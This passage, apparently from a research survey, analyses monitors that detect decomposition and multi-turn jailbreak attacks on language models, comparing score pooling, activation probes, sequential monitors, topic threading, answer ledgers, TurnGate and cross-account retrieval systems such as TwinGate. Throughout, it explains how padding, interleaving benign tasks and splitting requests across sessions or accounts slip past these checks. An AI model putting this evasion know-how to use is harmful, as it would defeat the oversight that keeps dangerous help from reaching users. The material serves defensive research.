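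The maximum runs into the same problem sooner. With a limit of 0.6, it would flag 64% of honest users within 50 turns. Short tests can easily miss this. Corll included 60 benign conversations with one suspicious turn among three or four ordinary ones, and none set off an alarm. But in conversations that short, users have few chances to produce a second or third suspicious turn.

Real users also differ from one another. Suppose that a fifth of them, perhaps security staff and biologists, get high scores on 10% of their turns, and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 2%, but the service now flags 57% of this group after 50 turns and nearly all of them after 400. There are far fewer false alarms at 400 turns than in the table, but they all fall on people whose work resembles misuse. A service should therefore measure false alarms by occupation or topic as well as by length.

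### The same trade-off over long texts

Researchers have measured this trade-off directly in activation probes, which are very small classifiers that read the internal state of the model handling a request. A probe usually scores every token, so the designer has to pool thousands of token scores into one, which raises the same problem as pooling scores across turns.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful examples by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. They used short texts both to train the probes in the table and to choose the limits.

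| How the probe pools its token scores | Long attacks missed | Benign long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, after training with attention weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, with 20 separate scores per token | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores misses almost every attack because the harmful request is a tiny part of the text. Taking the maximum catches every attack, but any of the 900,000 tokens in a benign text of this length can trigger a false flag. If errors were independent, two false spikes per million tokens would flag about 83% of benign texts. Another version of the maximum in the same tests flagged only 7.8% of long benign texts and missed 0.4% of long attacks.

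The rolling average in the last row is a compromise. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced it, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention weights. A single high score can't trigger it, because the neighbouring scores bring the average down, and text outside the window can't dilute it. Training an attention probe on long texts worked about as well, missing 1.3% and flagging 1.2%, but took 22 times as much compute.

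On multi-turn conversations the compromise worked less well. It missed 26% of the attacks and flagged 11% of benign conversations about security. The average missed 63% and flagged 8%, while one of the maxima missed 3% and flagged 70%. The benign set appears to contain only about 60 conversations, so these false positive rates are rough, but the direction is the same.

Anthropic's streaming classifiers also average over short stretches. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one token with an unusually high score can't get a whole exchange flagged. More attacks got through with shorter or much longer stretches. Averaging over 16 tokens also worked better than training on the running maximum.

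In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) come closest to summing the k highest scores. They train a probe on the mean of its eight highest 16-token averages, so a confident verdict needs evidence from several places in the text. They also penalise uneven scores in benign texts. At a 1% false positive rate, the combined method raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The pooling rule may account for little of this gain. On chemistry questions, changing only the pooling raised a version of AUC that emphasises low false positive rates from 78.9% to 81.0% with one model. That increase is smaller than the variation between training runs.

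He and colleagues also found that the probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, because sustained expert discussion can look like planning. They add that an attacker who knew about the probe might dilute its evidence with benign text.

Pooling over tokens is easier than pooling over a history in one respect: a harmful request inside a long text usually occupies consecutive tokens, which suits a rolling average. A decomposition attack can scatter its questions across a history, so there may be no single stretch that looks bad.

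### Letting the limit rise

Given the last column of the table of honest histories, an obvious correction is to raise the limit as the history grows. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows why a fixed limit can't be right at every text length in a related field, detecting AI-written text. A score averaged over more text fluctuates less, and its typical value may change too, so a limit that gives the intended false positive rate at one length gives a different rate at another.

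But a rising limit lets an attacker regain some of the benefit of padding. Suppose a project needs answers to ten questions, each scoring 0.6. With a fixed limit of five, the service stops the user at the fifth question, however many benign turns the user adds. With the rising limit, a user who has already sent 190 benign turns can ask all ten, because the limit at 200 turns is 11.

Padding at least takes many turns under this rule. Going from 50 turns to 400 raises the limit by 12, or about one extra suspicious turn for every 29 turns added. With the plain average, two benign turns were enough to keep nine suspicious ones under the limit of 0.5.

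The service could stop a burst of questions after a long benign opening by also applying the limit of five to every stretch of 50 turns. Over 400 turns, checking eight separate stretches would flag about 2.5% of honest users, and checking overlapping stretches would flag more. An attacker who left 12 benign turns between questions would never ask more than four in one stretch.

Repeated checks of this kind can produce many false alarms if the designer doesn't correct for the repetition. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that monitor AI evaluations for change, applied a standard statistical test to a rolling window without this correction. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A method designed to allow checks at any time kept the rate to 3%.

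Schirmer and colleagues show how to set a limit that allows for repetition. They count a false alarm once per sequence, if any step in a safe sequence crosses the limit, and choose the limit from n labelled examples so that

(n / (n + 1)) × observed false alarm rate + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target rate.

The guarantee covers the average false alarm rate on new sequences that resemble the examples, so it does not extend to long conversations if the limit was calibrated on short ones. A service could set a separate limit for each length band, but for a target rate of 0.1%, the formula requires at least 999 safe histories per band. With exactly 999, the limit must be set so that it flags none of them. The longest histories most need their own limits, but they are rare, so their bands will have the least data.

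With bands, a user can also pad a conversation just enough to reach the next band's higher limit, so a limit that rises smoothly is preferable. Neither kind of limit can make up for a weak turn score. *How Short Is Too Short?* proves, for its averaged scores, that halving the gap between the two kinds of text quadruples the length needed to tell them apart.

### Duplicates, expiry and a second reader

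Removing duplicates is probably the easiest improvement. Honest people rephrase questions when the first answer doesn't help, and an administrator who asks about the same password setting five times would reach a limit of five with one problem. If near-identical prompts count once, the score measures how many different suspicious things a person has asked. This does little to help a decomposition attack, which needs different pieces of information. Removing duplicates also keeps one repetitive topic from filling the buffer. The service should still count repetitions separately, because people trying to get past a refusal also repeat themselves, and Corll's formula treats near-identical messages as a strong warning sign.

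Slow expiry removes entries after a fixed time, such as 30 days. An honest user who sends 50 turns a month has a 0.3% chance of reaching five high scores in any one month. Over a year the chance is about 4%, or somewhat more if the 30 days can begin on any date. Without expiry, all 600 of the year's turns would count, and the same user would almost certainly set off the alarm. Slow expiry has the same weaknesses as a sum that fades with time. A patient attacker can ask four questions a month indefinitely, and expiry doesn't help an honest user who sends 400 turns within the 30 days.

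The remaining option is to have the count trigger a second review instead of a refusal. This has helped in published systems that review single requests. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe built by Cunningham and colleagues passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model, which reviewed about 8% of cases, gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

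Long histories give the second reader more chances to wrongly flag honest users. If 90% of honest users with 400 turns reach the limit, a reader that wrongly flags 1% of them still flags 0.9% of all honest users with histories that long. It will also review many of them more than once, because each new high-scoring prompt changes the buffer. Ten readings with a 1% error rate could flag up to 10% of the honest users who are read ten times. The true figure would probably be lower, because successive buffers are nearly identical and the reader would tend to reach the same verdict.

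The buffer experiment already included a second reader, and most of its flags were still wrong. Llama-3-70B gained much more from the buffer than the smaller model did, so a current model would probably do better. But even a very good reader can judge only what the buffer contains. If an administrator explains early that she runs the server, that message scores 0.05 and never enters the buffer, so the reader sees only her questions about passwords. Storing the neighbouring turns with each suspicious prompt would restore some of this context, but an attacker can also write a reassuring explanation.

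## Separating mixed topics to recover a hidden purpose

A monitor that reads the whole record would see the administrator's explanation as well as her questions, but also everything else she had asked about, so it would have to work out which messages belong together. The rules described so far add up how suspicious each turn looks. A language model that reads all the turns can instead look for an aim that would explain several of them, even if none looks suspicious alone.

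Some evidence suggests that the history helps with this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined the internal states of several language models. Harmful conversations were easiest to tell from harmless ones when the model had read the full conversation. Removing the history, or condensing the conversation into a single message, generally made them harder to tell apart. The difference also grew towards the end of an attack. This may be, the paper suggests, because later turns express the harmful aim more openly, but a decomposition attack can work without any such turn.

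### Why unrelated tasks hide a purpose

To keep the example harmless, suppose a service wants to notice people who are planning surprise parties. One user sends 12 messages. Eight are about a tax return and marathon training. The other four ask for:

- a room for thirty people at the Station Hotel (message 2)
- a cake recipe scaled up to serve thirty (message 5)
- a group chat with everyone in the team except one person (message 9)
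- a five-kilometre running route that ends at the Station Hotel (message 12)

The colleague missing from the chat is a keen runner, and the route will lead her to the party. But each message has an innocent explanation. The room could be for a meeting, the cake could be for a charity sale, the missing colleague may have changed jobs, and the route looks like part of the marathon training.

In principle, the eight other messages should hardly matter, because party planners and everyone else are about equally likely to send them. But the model has to find the four relevant messages, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of messages. Twelve messages contain 495 groups of four, and 100 contain nearly four million. A language model doesn't check these groups one by one, but a long, mixed record gives it more chances to overlook the right group. It may also see a purpose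 in a group that has none, so honest people with varied histories may set off false alarms.

### Two studies of injected tasks

Two related papers reached very different conclusions about how well language models do this. The first, the 2025 workshop paper *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, used 50 tasks for AI agents in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment. Splitting harmful tasks into benign-looking subtasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Off-the-shelf language models, used as monitors, read the subtasks and judged whether the user's intent was malicious, with up to 86% accuracy. Accuracy dropped drastically when unrelated benign subtasks were mixed in. Basic prompt engineering and ensembles of monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not naturally better monitors.

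The successor, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, calls defending against such attacks "surprisingly easy". Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, and each task has a version split into benign parts. The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. With each new request, the monitor reads all the requests so far and judges them as a whole.

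Its 93% defence success rate was higher than those of Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and it cut costs by 90% and latency by 50%. It withstood random tasks combined with automated red teaming, in which a program searches for attacks that get through.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The workshop paper tested basic changes to the prompt, while its successor used a prompt carefully engineered for this task. A cumulative monitor also checks at every request, which gives it more chances to catch the attack, sometimes before much unrelated material has built up, but also more chances to flag an honest user. The headline figures also measure different things. Accuracy falls when a monitor flags harmless sequences, whereas a defence success rate, as the term is normally used, counts only the attacks.

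The kind of filler may matter too. A monitor can probably filter out random tasks more easily than the overlapping topics in a real person's history. Anyone testing a monitor should also hide test projects in real, mixed records.

A later test suggests that the 93% depends heavily on the prompt and the dataset. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the sequential monitor, which blocks a conversation when its estimated probability of malicious intent exceeds 0.5. They ran it on chemistry and cybersecurity conversations, each with a single aim and no unrelated tasks mixed in. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, the monitor still missed 41% of attacks and blocked 35% of benign conversations. The benign conversations were deliberately hard to tell apart from the attacks because they shared technical vocabulary.

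In one false positive, a user asked three academic questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking, and the sequential monitor blocked the second. The monitor's input includes only the user's requests, so it could not take into account that the replies were ordinary social science. This design can misjudge other honest users who study or work with harmful subjects, because they will build up many such requests.

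Rereading everything also takes more computation as the record grows. If a user sends 100 requests of 100 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the record after every request reads 505,000 tokens in total, about fifty times as many as if it read each request once. A service can avoid much of this computation by storing the model's intermediate results for the part of the record that hasn't changed. But very long records are also harder to judge. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that when transcripts of AI agents' work exceeded 50,000 tokens, monitors reading them whole gave malicious and benign transcripts nearly the same scores. Extracting the relevant facts first restored most of the difference.

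### Attention over turn summaries

Summarising each turn once and comparing the summaries reduces the compute needed to process a conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes a detector that does this with two networks. A small language model turns each message separately into a list of 768 numbers. A second network compares these summaries and can also use individual words for more detail.

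Reading each turn separately takes less computation because of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to every other. The detector reads up to 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens. Each layer of the network processes about 37.7 million token pairs if it reads the turns as one text, but about 1.6 million if it reads them separately. Comparing the turns' summaries adds relatively little. Since a message's summary doesn't depend on the rest of the conversation, a service could also store it and process only the new message each time.

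On 14,038 conversations, the small detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of benign conversations. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks and flagged 5.8% of benign conversations. But the detector had an advantage because its training set of nearly 99,000 conversations came partly from the same public collections as the benign test conversations.

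When the paper replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%. Averaging summaries causes the same dilution as averaging turn scores. A version that compared the summaries but couldn't look back at the words caught 90.8% of attacks but flagged 5.1% of benign conversations. The paper attributes the extra false alarms to ordinary instructional conversations, which often progress step by step as attacks do. A detector that relies on how a conversation progresses is therefore most likely to wrongly flag honest users who are learning a subject in stages.

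These results don't show how well the detector handles interleaving. Most of the attacks in the test set were gradual escalation, role-play or other jailbreaks. Another 729 had one harmful turn inside a benign conversation, which tests padding. Only 94 of the 5,856 attacks came from a collection that splits a harmful request into fragments, so the detector could have missed all of them and lost just 1.6 percentage points of recall. The paper doesn't break its results down by type of attack.

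The training labels are also a poor fit for decomposition attacks. A training conversation counts as an attack only if some reply contains harmful content, so a conversation made up of individually harmless answers counts as safe even if the answers are dangerous together. The detector also uses a rolling window of 24 turns, which can fill up with unrelated messages.

### Sorting turns into topic threads

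If unrelated messages make a purpose hard to see, a service can sort the record into topics and score each one separately. In the party example, the monitor would read one short thread about the party, one about tax and one about running. Padding the tax thread would not affect the party thread.

Research on other kinds of record suggests that language models can sort large blocks of work well. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut recordings of people working at computers into two to four pieces each and shuffled together the pieces from 2 to 15 tasks. Their system keeps a profile of each task, with a summary and a list of identifiers such as file names and web addresses. It compares each new activity with the profiles and either adds it to the closest one or starts a new task. At the end, it merges tasks with the same objective.

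The sorted tasks agreed almost perfectly with the true ones, averaging 0.974 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell only from 0.980 with two pieces per task to 0.968 with four. But every piece contained at least ten consecutive activities, which gave the system plenty of context, whereas someone who interleaves a hidden project may return to it for a single message.

Chat is closer to that situation, and the results there are worse. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort messages from busy technical chat rooms into separate dialogues. Overall agreement was good, at 0.83 on the same scale, but only 45% of the true dialogues came out with exactly the right messages. The best specialised systems in the comparison recovered about half. A system can therefore have high overall agreement and still make frequent small errors, and in a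 decomposition attack one missing message may be the one that reveals the purpose.

Two features of that system would be hard to reproduce in a live scorer. The best version reads up to 15 messages after the one it is sorting, and a scorer that must decide before the model replies won't have those messages. It also uses speakers' names, which don't help when all the requests come from one person.

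Long gaps between related messages also make topics harder to separate. In the chat rooms, about 99% of replies referred to one of the previous 49 messages, so Takada and colleagues showed the model only the previous 50. If a user returned to a project after more than 50 other messages, the model would not see the earlier part of it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) found a related weakness in school students' group discussions. Models had much more difficulty placing a turn correctly when a speaker resumed an earlier idea after an interruption.

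#### The party, sorted twice

Suppose the monitor gives a thread a score of 0.1 if it contains one of the four party requests, 0.2 for two, 0.5 for three and 0.9 for all four, and raises an alarm at 0.7. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how a purpose can become clear only with the last request.

When the messages are sorted into the correct threads, the hotel room, the cake, the group chat and the running route are all in the party thread. That thread scores 0.1 after message 2, 0.2 after message 5, 0.5 after message 9 and 0.9 after message 12, which triggers the alarm. The eight messages about tax and marathon training don't affect its score.

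If the monitor files the running route under marathon training, the party thread stops at 0.5, a score that would also fit an ordinary office celebration. The running thread just gains one more route, and neither thread reaches 0.7. The monitor has every message it needs but misses the party because it never evaluates the four messages together.

The monitor could correct this by using the hotel's name. Jiang and colleagues use identifiers like it to link the parts of a task, and a system that detected the Station Hotel in both threads might move the route or merge the two. But another user could send the same 12 messages while organising a retirement lunch that everyone knows about. The colleague missing from the chat has moved abroad, and the user wants to run to the hotel on the day, so her route belongs with her training. If the monitor files it with the lunch, the thread scores 0.9 and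 she gets a false alarm.

Sorting messages into the right threads requires knowing the user's purpose, which is what the threads were supposed to reveal. A service can reduce the effect of sorting errors by counting an ambiguous message in more than one thread, but it will then flag harmless activity as well as the hidden purpose it is looking for.

Jiang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they checked a sample of their system's decisions. In 6.8% of the labels, the system had treated one phase of a task as a separate task, such as splitting data cleaning from the analysis it was for. Another 2.4% were wrong because different tasks shared the same files or tools. In a thread-based scorer, the first error would help an attacker, and the second could hurt an honest user with two separate projects in the same field. Sorting can also lose the administrator's explanation, as the buffer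 did, if the explanation ends up in a different thread from her password questions.

This approach takes a moderate amount of computation. Takada and colleagues make one model call per message, and their nine-billion-parameter model runs on a single consumer graphics card. After sorting a message, the service needs to reread only the thread that changed. If it also merges threads occasionally, it needs to compare only their profiles, not every message in them.

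### A ledger of what the user has obtained

A different approach is to keep a ledger of what the user has received instead of inferring what the user seems to want. The ledger lists the information or capabilities that earlier answers supplied. Unrelated conversations neither add to the relevant entries nor remove any. In the party example, the ledger would have four entries after the running route, whichever thread the route belonged to.

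*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tests this idea in mathematics tutoring, where the unwanted outcome is a student getting the full answer to a homework problem from the tutor. When a student brings a problem, the system solves it and stores the solution as a graph of steps. Before the tutor's reply goes out, the system checks which steps the reply gives away and which others the student could then work out. It compares the content of the reply with the steps, so rewording the question makes no difference.

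In one of their problems, a student calculates the fare for a bus that travels at 54 km per hour for three hours and then at 41 km per hour for two. The fare is 7 cents per kilometre. The four steps give 162 km, 82 km, 244 km and 1,708 cents. The system withholds a reply if it would let the student derive the final answer or more than half of the steps. It could release the first two distances, which are exactly half. If the next reply also showed how to add them, the student could derive three of the four steps, so the system would send a guiding question instead. Steps that the student has already solved don't count against the limit.

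The ledger worked well against students who asked for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers. When the system checked only the current session, these requests succeeded 58% of the time with one tutor and 100% with another. With the ledger, they succeeded 8% and 18% of the time, and simulated honest students still completed 98% of their problems.

Its results on split requests, which are closer to a decomposition attack, were much weaker. When students asked for one step per session, the ledger did no better than a check that started afresh each session. Both let through 6% of attempts with one tutor and 7% with the other. In a simulation with longer problems, the ledger reduced successful attempts from 33.8% to 24.6%. Many of the remaining successes came from students who could already do some of the steps, and a ledger can't record prior knowledge.

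In the simulation, lowering the limit from half of the steps to a quarter reduced successful split requests to 13.6%, but it also cut the share of problems that weaker honest students finished from 94.0% to 85.9%. With a ledger, the honest users at risk are those who need a lot of help with one subject.

The system also has to recognise what each reply contains. Muttineni and colleagues used a language model to turn problems and solutions into steps, and it matched 82% of the renumbered problems to their originals. When the tutors' own smaller models did this instead, the share of answers leaked rose from 8% and 18% to 20% and 43%. Interleaving can't dilute the ledger, but the ledger will lack any answer that the parser misses. The system must also solve each problem once and check each reply, which takes extra computation. The stored record is small because it contains steps and values rather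 than conversations.

Harmful projects don't come with a reference solution, which is the main obstacle to using a ledger against them. A service would need to list what each dangerous project requires, including alternative routes to the same result, and keep that list secret. Sun and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing ledgers with exact labels, but a real service would have to produce the labels from ordinary text.

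### Asking whether the next answer completes the set

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues propose, learns this judgement from examples, so it needs no explicit list. After the language model drafts a reply, TurnGate processes the draft together with the whole conversation. It blocks the reply if it predicts that sending it would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. Two users can therefore ask the same question and get different outcomes, depending on whether the draft gives general guidance or supplies the missing detail.

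To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 attack conversations and 8,000 benign ones about chemistry and cybersecurity. They marked the turn in each attack at which the accumulated answers first became sufficient. They then rewarded TurnGate for blocking at exactly that turn and penalised it for missing the turn, blocking too early or interrupting a benign conversation.

The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on test conversations that started from different questions.

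| Monitor | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked before the completing turn | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 83.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41.2% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Untrained monitor that also reads replies, GPT-5.2 | 78.7% | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate, based on Qwen3-4B | 17.7% | 40.9% | 16.6% |

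TurnGate has the best balance, but the table doesn't show that this is because it reads the reply. The untrained monitor that could read replies missed far more attacks than the sequential monitor using the same model, perhaps because it was prompted to judge only whether the current exchange produced harmful content. Much of TurnGate's advantage probably comes from training on labelled turns.

TurnGate also blocked about as many attacks too early as at the right turn. Early blocks still stop the attack, but they suggest that TurnGate often reacts to a conversation that resembles an attack rather than recognising that the set is complete. Its weaker performance on unfamiliar subjects also suggests this. When Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity.

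Interleaving could affect TurnGate's decision, although in principle it should not, because an answer about tax does not help anyone plan a surprise party. TurnGate is a small language model and, like any other reader, has to find the relevant answers in the mixed record. Each conversation in its training data had one aim, and Shen and colleagues leave longer conversations with several aims to future work. Before relying on TurnGate for mixed records, a service would need to train and test it on them.

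TurnGate has four billion parameters and outputs a single token, so Shen and colleagues consider the added delay negligible. But it rereads the growing conversation each turn, and the service has to finish a reply before showing any of it. Users accustomed to seeing answers appear word by word would notice the wait.

The 16.6% of benign conversations that TurnGate blocked came from the same deliberately difficult set, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The people most likely to be wrongly blocked are those with legitimate technical questions about chemicals or computer security, especially if they ask for enough detail to complete something. TurnGate can detect when a set of answers is complete, but that doesn't show what the user will do with them. In the party example, even a perfect version would withhold the running route from both the party planner and the woman organising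 the retirement lunch.

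## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

TurnGate, like any monitor that reads only one conversation, can judge a set of answers only if they are all in the same record. If the party planner asks for the hotel room in one chat and the running route in another, the monitor never receives the full set. The simplest remedy is to keep one record for each account across sessions.

### A record for each account

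Suppose the user whose four questions each score 0.6 asks each one in a fresh session. A scorer that adds up the four highest scores from the whole account, with a limit of 2.0, stops the fourth question just as it would in one long conversation.

Keeping a score for each account takes very little storage. A running sum or a CUSUM requires one number per account, and keeping the four highest scores requires four. The service needs to keep people's messages only if a language model is going to read them later. But an account's history is much longer than a conversation, so more honest users eventually reach any fixed limit. A service that moves from scoring conversations to scoring accounts therefore has to set new limits.

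The record also covers only one account. If the same user asks two questions through one account and two through another, each pair adds up to only 1.2 and neither account triggers an alarm. Large operations have many accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic on the reseller networks behind the distillation campaigns: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." Anthropic says these networks also spread their traffic across its own interface and third-party cloud platforms, so one set of account records may cover only part of an operation.

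Some operations also use several companies' models, so no single company has a record of everything the operators asked. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work.

When accounts don't show which requests belong together, the service has to work it out from the requests themselves. Three published systems do this by searching other sessions or accounts for requests that seem to serve the same purpose.

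### Retrieve, then classify

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a search. The service keeps a bank of past queries. An encoder, a small network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), compares each new query with the bank and retrieves the few most similar ones. A guard model then reads the new query alongside the retrieved ones, infers what task they would serve, and labels it harmful or benign. It is prompted to answer "benign" if the queries share no coherent purpose.

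The search is the hard part because an ordinary encoder groups texts by subject. It would put the Station Hotel booking near other hotel bookings and the cake recipe near other recipes. To find a hidden project, it has to put the booking and the recipe near each other.

Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small encoder called MiniLM on pairs of queries from the same task. For a query a and its partner b, the training tries to reduce

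−log( e^(s(a, b)/t) / Σ e^(s(a, j)/t) ),

where s is the similarity of two vectors and t is a constant. The sum runs over b and the queries from other tasks in the same batch. The value falls as a moves closer to b than to the rest, whatever the two queries are about. (The full formula also makes the comparison from b's side.) The result, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has 22 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training it took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

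The test data came from the same collection of split tasks as the sequential monitor's. The test set contained 334 tasks that the encoder had not seen in training. Half were harmful, and each had about six queries. The test treated each query in turn as the new one, and the encoder had to find the other queries from the same task. The main measure was Recall@10, the share of those other queries that appeared among the new query's ten nearest neighbours.

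Recall@10 was 0.766 with the original wording and fell to 0.649 when another model reworded the queries. At 0.649, the top ten results included roughly three of the five other queries in a typical task. The best off-the-shelf encoder in the comparison was more than 25 times as large but scored 0.588 on the reworded queries.

#### What the neighbours add

Llama-3.1-8B, used as the guard model, flagged 49.5% of harmful queries with one neighbour, 66.0% with three and 76.5% with five. Its false positives also rose, from about 42 of the 903 benign queries with one neighbour (inferred from the published precision figures) to 81 (9.0%) with five. Across the four guard models, the false positive rate with five neighbours ranged from 3.5% to 14.4%. The guard with the lowest rate missed 41% of harmful queries.

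The paper also tested the guard without the search, giving it five queries that all came from the same task. Llama's recall hardly changed, at 77.5%, but its false positive rate would have been only about 5%. Better retrieval would therefore catch few additional attacks with this guard. It would mainly help honest users, whose queries the system had combined with other people's.

These rates are too high for automatic blocking. The 91% precision is inflated because more than half of the test queries were harmful. If one query in a thousand were harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The false positive rate is also per query, so a benign project of six queries would have a 43% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower because queries from one project tend to have the same neighbours. Liao and colleagues present the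 system as a tool for monitoring and triage, not as a complete defence.

#### Close neighbours do the damage

In a real service, most of the queries in the bank would come from other users. To simulate this, the paper mixed the test queries with 50,000 real user queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It measured how often the nearest neighbour came from the right task, and added two kinds of interference.

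| What the bank contained | Nearest neighbour from the right task |
|---|---|
| 50,000 ordinary queries | 95.7% |
| The same, plus all the queries from 24 other split tasks | 91.0% |
| The same 50,000, plus five closely related queries from other tasks | 77.2% |

The 24 other tasks added about 144 queries and lowered the search's performance by less than five percentage points. Five queries chosen for their closeness lowered it by more than 18. Similar requests with a different purpose were therefore a serious problem for the search, while a large volume of unrelated material, which is what padding supplies, hardly affected it.

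The test somewhat disadvantages IntentAlign-MiniLM, because the paper used that encoder to pick the five closest queries. It still did better than the four other encoders on this measure. The average also combines very different results for harmful and benign tasks. With both kinds of interference present, the nearest neighbour was right for 88% to 96% of benign queries, depending on the encoder, but for only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

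A busy service will have many close neighbours, because people organising office events ask about rooms and cakes, and server administrators ask about password settings. The experiment measured only the search, and the guard's own results come from a bank that held only split tasks, so it is unclear how many more honest users the guard would flag with a bank that also held close neighbours.

The same method works with a bank that covers one account or all traffic. A single-account bank links a user's sessions and can't confuse that user with strangers, provided nobody else uses the account. A bank that covers all traffic can also link accounts, but every stranger's query becomes a possible neighbour.

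### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which everyone's requests arrive in a single anonymous stream with no account names, session numbers or network addresses. The system has to link requests by their content alone, and it does so without having a language model read them.

TwinGate has two encoders. One is a standard encoder that represents what a request literally says. The other has special training to represent what a request might be for. A shared store keeps both vectors for every earlier request, along with the decision to allow or block it. For each new request, the system takes two steps:

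1. It finds the earlier request with the closest literal meaning. If the two are similar enough, it treats the new request as a repeat and copies the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it finds the earlier request with the closest purpose. If the two are similar enough, it blocks the new request, and if not, it allows it.

Step 2 requires only a close match in purpose and doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful, because the training is supposed to leave only the fragments of harmful tasks close together. The training uses nearly the same formula as IntentAlign-MiniLM, but only harmful fragments take the role of *a*. Benign requests appear only in the sum, so the training pushes harmful fragments away from them and never pulls benign requests towards one another. The training also groups the original harmful request with its fragments, which gives very different fragments a common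 point to move towards.

Step 1 keeps step 2 from blocking people who ask popular questions. Suppose two people use the same words to ask how to reset a password. The purpose encoder gives both requests the same vector, so step 2 alone would block the second person. Because step 1 comes first, the second person gets the same decision as the first.

#### Results on its own data

The dataset contains 3.62 million requests, including fragments of about 8,700 harmful tasks. A tenth of the tasks were held out for testing. TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in more than 76% of attacks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests.

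The first fragment of a new project normally gets through because nothing in the store matches it. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, when the attacker already had one or two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one delayed the first block to request 3.40 and lowered recall from 77% to 73%. Requiring three delayed it to 4.11 and lowered recall to 51%.

The paper also reports a live test against an automated attacker, whose attack success rate was about 0.99 without a defence and 0.09 with TwinGate. The rate with TwinGate is lower than a recall of 76% would suggest because, according to the paper, the attacker's failed attempts stay in the store and give later fragments more to match. When attackers adapted to the defence, the rate rose to 0.18 at most, even for an attacker with full access to the encoder's weights. Allowing more attempts made little difference.

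To explain this resistance, Sun and colleagues argue that long projects become exponentially harder, since each new fragment must stay away from all the earlier ones. If every earlier fragment rules out a share γ of the usable wordings, finding the ith takes on the order of

1 / (1 − γ)^(i − 1)

tries. This is less reassuring for short projects. With γ at 0.2 (an invented value), the tenth fragment takes about seven tries, but the fourth takes only two.

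At a false positive rate of 0.2% per request, a person who sends 400 requests has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. More importantly, the paper's benign set excludes any request that the source dataset or a safety classifier marked as potentially unsafe. This is a sensible way to keep harmful requests out, but it probably also removed many honest questions about security or chemistry, so the 0.2% rate applies only to people whose requests don't look unsafe.

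#### A later test by an overlapping team

Bowen Sun led both *TwinGate* and the 2026 study of attacks across unlinkable identities, and the papers share one other author. In the later study, Sun and colleagues ran the public version of TwinGate on 91 programming tasks with matched controls, which are benign requests for the same capabilities. They considered a defence acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests.

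TwinGate had no useful setting under these rules. Settings that met only the limit on matched controls blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The setting that met both limits blocked nothing, so every attack succeeded.

The set-up explains part of the contrast with the earlier results. The programming requests were long, typically 1,300 to 1,800 tokens, but the adapted system read only the first 64. In a typical matched control, more than half of those 64 tokens came from a template shared by all the matched controls. An approximate search, used to save time, also found the true nearest neighbour for only 17% of attack requests, compared with 78% of matched controls.

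The template may also explain why a filter could block half of ordinary traffic but almost no matched controls. The matched controls must have looked like repeats of one another to an encoder that read only their openings. Step 1 would then have copied the decision to allow the first control to the rest.

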